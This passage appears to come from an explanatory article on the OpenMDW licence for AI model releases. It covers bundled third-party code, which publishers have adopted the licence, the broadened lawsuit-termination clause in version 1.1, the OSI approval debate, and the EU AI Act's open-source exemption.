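Dolan's reading is more natural, and his public statements would help a user in court. But the Linux Foundation does not own the models. The publisher, or a company that later buys it, is the party that might try to end a licence, and an FAQ written by someone else does not bind either of them. Sado's sentence would give users of future releases firmer protection with almost no downside.

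Even on Dolan's reading, the user carries a risk that is hard to manage. In the message Winslow replied to, Behlendorf noted that a user accused of infringement may have no quick way to fix a model, because the fix could require changing the training data and retraining. A software company, by contrast, can often rewrite the disputed code. OpenMDW at least leaves users responsible only for their own losses, whereas Meta's Llama 4 licence also requires them to cover third-party claims against Meta over their use of the model.

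### MIT-licensed code inside a release

A model release often contains code by other people. Dolan assured the OSI's reviewers that OpenMDW does not affect software shipped alongside the Model Materials, but Chestek replied that it might affect software inside them. Model Materials are whatever the publisher provides under the agreement, including work it did not write, so she read an MIT-licensed package included in a release as also being under OpenMDW. If the publisher then broke the MIT License and the package's author sued, the author would lose the right to use the model.

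Dolan said that OpenMDW does not relicense other people's code. A publisher that includes an MIT-licensed package unchanged, with its MIT label, normally provides it under the MIT License alone, so the package is not part of the Model Materials. The publisher cannot replace the MIT License without the package author's permission. A publisher that modifies the package and wants its own changes under OpenMDW might apply both licences, and users would then have to follow both.

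Chestek pointed out that Dolan had missed the case where the package is unchanged but the publisher still applies both licences. She thought this quite likely, because the Linux Foundation promotes OpenMDW as one licence for every component of a release. The MIT License allows sublicensing, so the publisher could pass on fewer rights than it received. Dolan agreed that he should have included this case but thought the result was the same. The MIT License gives permission directly to anyone who obtains a copy, so users can rely on the author's permission whatever the publisher adds.

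That answer protects people who use the package, but Dolan confirmed that an author who sues over the package loses the licence to the rest of the release. Publishers can avoid some of the confusion by labelling third-party files clearly. The Linux Foundation seems to have expected this when it described OpenMDW as covering what is "not subject to other licenses".

### Who uses OpenMDW

On 31 August 2026, the Linux Foundation published a census of OpenMDW releases, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026). It counts 48 groups of models from 12 publishers, and NVIDIA published 30 of the groups. The models' uses range from chat and coding to weather forecasting and surgery.

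The main adopters that Dolan named in his submission were:

| Publisher | Models | Version |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Cosmos, Ising, Nemotron and Alpamayo | 1.1 |
| Arcee AI | Trinity | 1.1 |
| Poolside | Laguna S 2.1 | 1.1 |
| BAAI (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) | OpenSeek-Small | 1.0 |
| ByteDance | Seed-X | 1.0 |
| IBM, with the UK's Hartree Centre | SaltMarsh | 1.0 |

*Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* explains that Arcee AI changed licences because it thought Apache-2.0 worked well for code but left developers to consider weights, configuration files and data separately. The change covers existing Trinity models as well as new ones. Users may still distil the models, that is, train other models on their outputs.

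Searching a website for the licence's name does not give an accurate count of adopters. People copy popular models and convert them into formats that need less memory, so one model can appear in dozens of repositories. The census was meant to count only original releases. Labels can also be wrong. Hugging Face has at times listed BAAI's model under another licence, although the licence file in the repository is OpenMDW-1.0. And when a company announces that it is adopting OpenMDW, the licences on its older models do not automatically change. The Linux Foundation made clear that NVIDIA's May announcement covered only future releases in four model families.

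Dolan's submission on 13 August credited NVIDIA with 19 models, and the census less than three weeks later found 30 NVIDIA release groups. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the difference between them doesn't show a rate of growth. At the end of August, Dolan pointed the OSI's reviewers to a public index where they could follow later releases.

OpenMDW is still far from being the standard for open models, though White described it in 2025 as "positioned to become" that standard. Apache-2.0 was the most common licence among the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, and Fontana knew of no plans at Red Hat to use OpenMDW. Even Meta, which helped write OpenMDW, chose Apache-2.0 for the open-weight model it released on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

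## The lawsuit clause and whether OpenMDW-1.1 counts as open source

OpenMDW ends a user's licence if the user sues over the material. Many licences have a similar clause, including the two 2017 CDLA agreements, but OpenMDW-1.1's is unusually broad. The clause became the main point of dispute when the Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve the licence in August 2026.

### Which lawsuits end the licence

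Under OpenMDW-1.0, users lose the licence if they file, maintain or voluntarily take part in a lawsuit claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent. Version 1.1, which Dolan submitted to the OSI, extends this to lawsuits claiming copyright infringement.

A user who sues loses every right granted under the agreement, including rights in the code and documentation that came with the weights, whether the suit is against the publisher or another company that only runs the model. The one exception is a suit brought in response to a "corresponding lawsuit" against the user.

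| Lawsuit | OpenMDW-1.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist claims that the weights contain a copy of her book | Licence continues | Licence ends |
| A novelist claims only that a passage the model wrote copies her book | Licence continues | Licence continues |
| A company sued over the model countersues, claiming that the model infringes its copyright | Licence continues | Licence continues if the two suits "correspond" |
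| An author belongs to a class action claiming that the weights infringe copyright | Licence continues | Depends on whether she takes part voluntarily |

The novelist who sues only over a passage keeps her licence because the clause applies to claims about the Model Materials, not their outputs. Dolan compared a model to the image editor GIMP, which does not become an infringing work when someone uses it to copy a protected picture. In a real case, claims about the model and claims about its outputs would be hard to separate. A novelist who wants the publisher to stop the model reciting her book will probably also argue that the weights contain a copy of it, which would end her licence. The Munich court held that this was true of song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*.

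The agreement does not define "corresponding". Suppose a publisher sues a user over a patent on an unrelated product, and the user responds with a copyright claim over the model. A court might not treat the copyright claim as corresponding to the patent suit.

Class actions are the least certain case, because a US court can include everyone affected unless they opt out. An author who leads the case is plainly taking part voluntarily, but it is hard to say that of one who is included without doing anything. Filing a claim for a share of the settlement falls somewhere between the two.

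The software developer Rob Landley raised this problem in Dolan's thread, citing a copyright settlement between Anthropic and about 300,000 authors. He argued that if Anthropic's model Claude had been under OpenMDW-1.1, an author whose day job required Claude might have lost the job or harmed the employer by joining the case.

His example is not a perfect fit. That case was largely about Anthropic's use of pirated books, and a suit over how a developer obtained its training data does not necessarily claim that the model infringes. It would if the developer had released the same data under OpenMDW, because the data would then be part of the Model Materials. An employee's private lawsuit also should not end the employer's own licence. But a self-employed author could lose a tool she works with, and Landley was right about the scale of the change, since almost everyone owns copyrights, while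 getting a patent takes months or years of deliberate effort.

### Why version 1.1 added copyright

The Linux Foundation made the change after hearing from companies' legal teams. Dolan said the inspiration was NVIDIA's Open Model License, which already ended if the licensee filed a patent or copyright suit over the model.

He defended the clause mainly on grounds of symmetry, arguing that nobody should use a work under a licence while asking a court to declare the same work unlawful. When the Apache Software Foundation published Apache-2.0 in 2004, software publishers had most reason to fear patent suits. Model publishers have more reason to fear copyright suits, because models are built from large bodies of existing text, images and code. A clause limited to patents, like Apache-2.0's, would not address that risk.

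Dolan also drew on his time at IBM during its litigation with SCO, which claimed that the Linux kernel infringed its rights while SCO itself continued to distribute the kernel. Under OpenMDW-1.1, a company that did the same could still sue but would lose its licence. Stefano Maffulli, a former executive director of the OSI, found this persuasive and thought the clause might be "a net positive".

Chestek thought the comparison between patents and copyright failed. A company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, but infringing copyright requires copying, which the publisher chose to do. In her view, the clause therefore protects publishers from the people whose work they took. She would object to it in an ordinary software licence too, and told Dolan that open source developers "get exploited enough without being exploited by their own community".

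A publisher who is sued still has to defend the case, and the claimant can still win damages or a court order stopping distribution, so Chestek went too far in calling this "blanket immunity". The clause puts pressure only on claimants who depend on the model, since others lose nothing under it by suing. As more businesses build on open models, more copyright owners will be in that position.

### What a claimant would give up

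Dolan thought a developer with a genuine claim would lose nothing they wanted by suing. Other models are available, and few people would want to keep building on one they believed had copied their work. If the developer won, distribution of the model would probably end for everyone anyway.

This underestimates how hard switching would be. A company might spend a year building a product on a model before finding its own code inside the release. It would lose its licence on the day it sued, long before a court decided who was right. Many copyright cases end in a payment, after which distribution continues. Dolan said the claimant loses the licence while the suit lasts, but the agreement has no provision for restoring it. A claimant who dropped the case could perhaps download the model and accept the terms again.

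Dolan rejected an exception for people enforcing a licence in good faith, such as the author of an MIT-licensed package whose notice a publisher had removed. He argued that every claimant would claim good faith, and that a licence offers no way to judge motives. He also said such an author could still send demands and negotiate without risk, since only a lawsuit triggers the clause.

Kevin Fleming, who is not a lawyer, raised a problem with gathering evidence in Dolan's thread. A claimant can look for copied lines by reading a program's source code, but has to run a model to look for a copied novel, because reading the weights won't reveal it. After suing, the claimant no longer has permission to run the model, and Fleming presumed that the claimant's lawyers wouldn't have it either. Someone outside the case would have to produce any further evidence.

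A claimant can reduce this problem by collecting evidence before filing, and courts can usually order a defendant to provide more. If copyright doesn't cover weights in the United States, as Henderson and Lemley think likely, nobody there needs a licence to run a copy they already have.

Copyright clearly covers most of the code in a release, so losing the licence to the code would matter more. Fontana's first objection was about losing the code licence. He gave Dolan the example of a developer who sues because a model infringes their copyright and so loses the right to use Python code that came with it.

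Dolan replied that the parts of a release belong together. He argued that if only the licence to the weights ended, a claimant could sue over the weights and keep the architecture, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process), which he said had little use without the weights. Claimants would also, he argued, word their complaints to keep the parts they valued most. But Dolan also said that people might reuse a release's code without its model, a point McCoy Smith quotes in his reply to him, and this weakens the case for ending the licence to the code.

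A narrower clause could end the licence only for the component in dispute and anything useless without it. Publishers can already get a similar result by licensing their code under Apache-2.0 and only the weights under OpenMDW, but they would lose the convenience of a single licence.

### Earlier licences with similar clauses

Much of the argument was about whether the OSI had already approved anything comparable. It had approved licences with one half of the clause or the other, but the combination in OpenMDW-1.1 is new.

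| Licence | Lawsuit that triggers termination | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 | Patent claim over the work | Patent licence |
| MPL-2.0 (Mozilla Public License) | Patent claim over the work | Patent and copyright licences |
| OSL-3.0 (Open Software License) | Patent claim over the work, against the licensor or any licensee | Whole licence |
| OCLC-2.0 (OCLC Research Public License) | Any intellectual property claim over the program, against a contributor | Whole licence from that contributor |
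| OpenMDW-1.1 | Patent or copyright claim over the Model Materials, against anyone | Whole licence |

Ending copyright permission is therefore not new. Fontana first thought that MPL-2.0 ended only patent rights, but corrected himself after Luis Villa explained the clause's purpose. In a message that Fleming quotes in Dolan's thread, Villa says that losing a patent licence is often a "toothless" penalty. A large software company that often brought patent suits had said it would never ship MPL-2.0 software because of the clause, a reaction the licence's drafters "counted as a win".

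The copyright trigger has much less support. OCLC-2.0 is the only approved example that Dolan offered, and he admitted that he did not know the licence well and doubted that others on the list did. He called its clause arguably broader than OpenMDW's because it covers every kind of intellectual property claim. It is narrower in another respect, because a user who sues one contributor loses only that contributor's permission, whereas a user who sues another user under OpenMDW-1.1 loses all permissions under the licence.

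David Rudin found closer parallels in agreements for technical specifications, some dating from 2009, but nobody had submitted those to the OSI.

Fontana told Dolan that precedent could not decide the matter because, under the OSI's published rules, past approval of similar terms does not bind the organisation. Another participant in Dolan's thread, who had sat on the OSI board ten years earlier, suspected that the board at that time would have rejected an identical clause.

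### Which test the OSI should apply

The Open Source Definition does not mention lawsuits. Dolan argued that a licence which meets the definition's ten criteria should pass, and that people who dislike copyright termination should propose a change to the criteria for future submissions.

Fontana thought the clause might fail the ninth criterion, which forbids a licence from restricting "other software" distributed alongside the licensed work. He told Dolan that a model release is a bundle of separate things that happen to share a licence. If a claim about the weights ends someone's right to use the code, the licence may be restricting other software. Dolan answered that the code is part of the licensed work, just as documentation and test data are part of an ordinary software package. Dolan's argument is stronger, because the criterion's own example is a licence that requires open source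 terms for every program on the same disc, and OpenMDW places no conditions on anything outside the Model Materials.

But the OSI requires more than conformity to the definition. Under a 2021 version of its review rules, a licence must also provide "software freedom", which broadly means freedom to use, study, change and share a work without asking permission. Fontana quoted Dolan a further rule, under which participants' consensus that a licence does not ensure software freedom may justify rejecting it, even if they cannot name a criterion that it breaks. As he remembered it, the OSI adopted this language because sophisticated applicants kept arguing that it had to approve anything that did not literally violate the definition.

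Dolan was therefore wrong to treat software freedom as a new requirement. It is harder to say whether OpenMDW-1.1 fails that requirement. Simon Phipps, a former OSI president, said that it does, and Fontana saw the same underlying problem but did not fully accept Phipps's reasoning. The counterargument is that anyone may use the model for any purpose until they choose to sue over it.

McCoy Smith, who reports for the License Committee at board meetings of the Open Source Initiative (2026), asked the critics to be more specific about how the board should apply a software freedom test to OpenMDW-1.1 and two other AI licences under review. He also asked whether the test would apply equally to licences unrelated to AI. Fontana replied to Dolan's thread that the OSI was already supposed to consider software freedom. Another message in the thread suggested that the OSI could give reasons for each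 decision and build up precedent, as common-law courts do, instead of defining the term precisely in advance.

The OSI could at least fully explain its decision on OpenMDW-1.1, whichever way it goes. That would help future applicants more than it would help the Linux Foundation, which had no such explanation to consult when it drafted the clause.

One possible compromise is to approve only version 1.0. Chestek opposed 1.1 but told Dolan she would be open to approving 1.0 if the Linux Foundation clarified that users have no duty to clear other people's rights. Dolan was willing to have both versions reviewed, but expected 1.1 to become more widely used. Approving only 1.0 would leave NVIDIA's models, which account for most OpenMDW releases, under an unapproved licence.

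### The course of the review

Behlendorf had asked about approval more than a year earlier, in the June 2025 message that Winslow answered. He noted that the OpenMDW website called the licence "open source" although nobody had submitted it to the OSI. The eventual submission drew a large response. Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages between 13 and 31 August, including a reminder from Villa about the volume of posts. Most of the messages were about OpenMDW, and the participants had not settled the dispute by the end of the month.

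On 16 September 2026, Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), wrote in *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* that the OSI had encouraged the Linux Foundation to submit the licence. He expected a "messy" process because the OSI still had to learn whether its licences and procedures for software would suit models.

The 60-day review of OpenMDW-1.1 ended on 12 October. Under the 2021 rules, the board decides no later than its first available meeting after the review, though it can defer the decision for another 30 days of discussion. Reviews sometimes run late. A licence submitted in December 2024 received its committee recommendation the following March, partly because the committee was waiting for a certified translation, according to Chestek's correspondence in *Request for a new license review*.

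### An open source licence is not enough for open source AI

If the OSI approves OpenMDW-1.1, it will have approved the licence and not every model released under it. The OSI has a separate standard for AI systems, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which it adopted in October 2024. To meet it, a developer has to provide three things under suitable terms:

- the model's parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the training data;
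- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item resolves a question that the magazine Open Source For You raised about the OpenMDW submission: whether a model can be open if its training datasets are not available. The OSAID allows this if the developer describes all the data and says where others can get whatever is obtainable. The developer need not publish data that it cannot lawfully share.

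OpenMDW does not even require the description, so weights released alone under it meet neither the OSAID nor the requirements of the MOF's lowest class. A fuller release may also fail the OSAID. Dolan gave the example of a publisher that provides inference code and evaluation data but omits the code that prepared the training data, which OpenMDW allows but the OSAID does not.

Ordinary permissive licences have the same limit, since a programmer can release a compiled program under MIT without publishing the source. Smith told Dolan that the OSI assesses licences designed for AI against both definitions. For OpenMDW, the second assessment can show only that the terms suit a fully open system, so someone still has to check what each publisher has released.

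### The European exemption

Whether a licence counts as open source affects publishers' duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to businesses that build on the models. It exempts providers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

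The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It may require them to credit the original provider or to share changed versions on comparable terms. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence has such a threshold, so it would fail.

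OpenMDW-1.1 appears to pass, since its only condition on sharing is to keep the licence and notices. The Linux Foundation drafted OpenMDW with the Act in mind, and White described it in 2025 as "intended to be fully aligned" with the Act's references to open source licences. But he was writing about version 1.0, whose lawsuit clause covered only patent suits. The Act does not mention lawsuit clauses, so a regulator could ask whether users are free to use a model if they lose permission by suing to defend their own copyright. That seems unlikely to disqualify the licence, because the clause leaves everyone else's permission intact.

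The publisher has to meet the remaining conditions itself, by publishing the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and by not charging for the model. The Act does not require OSI approval, so a publisher would not lose the exemption merely because the OSI rejected the licence.
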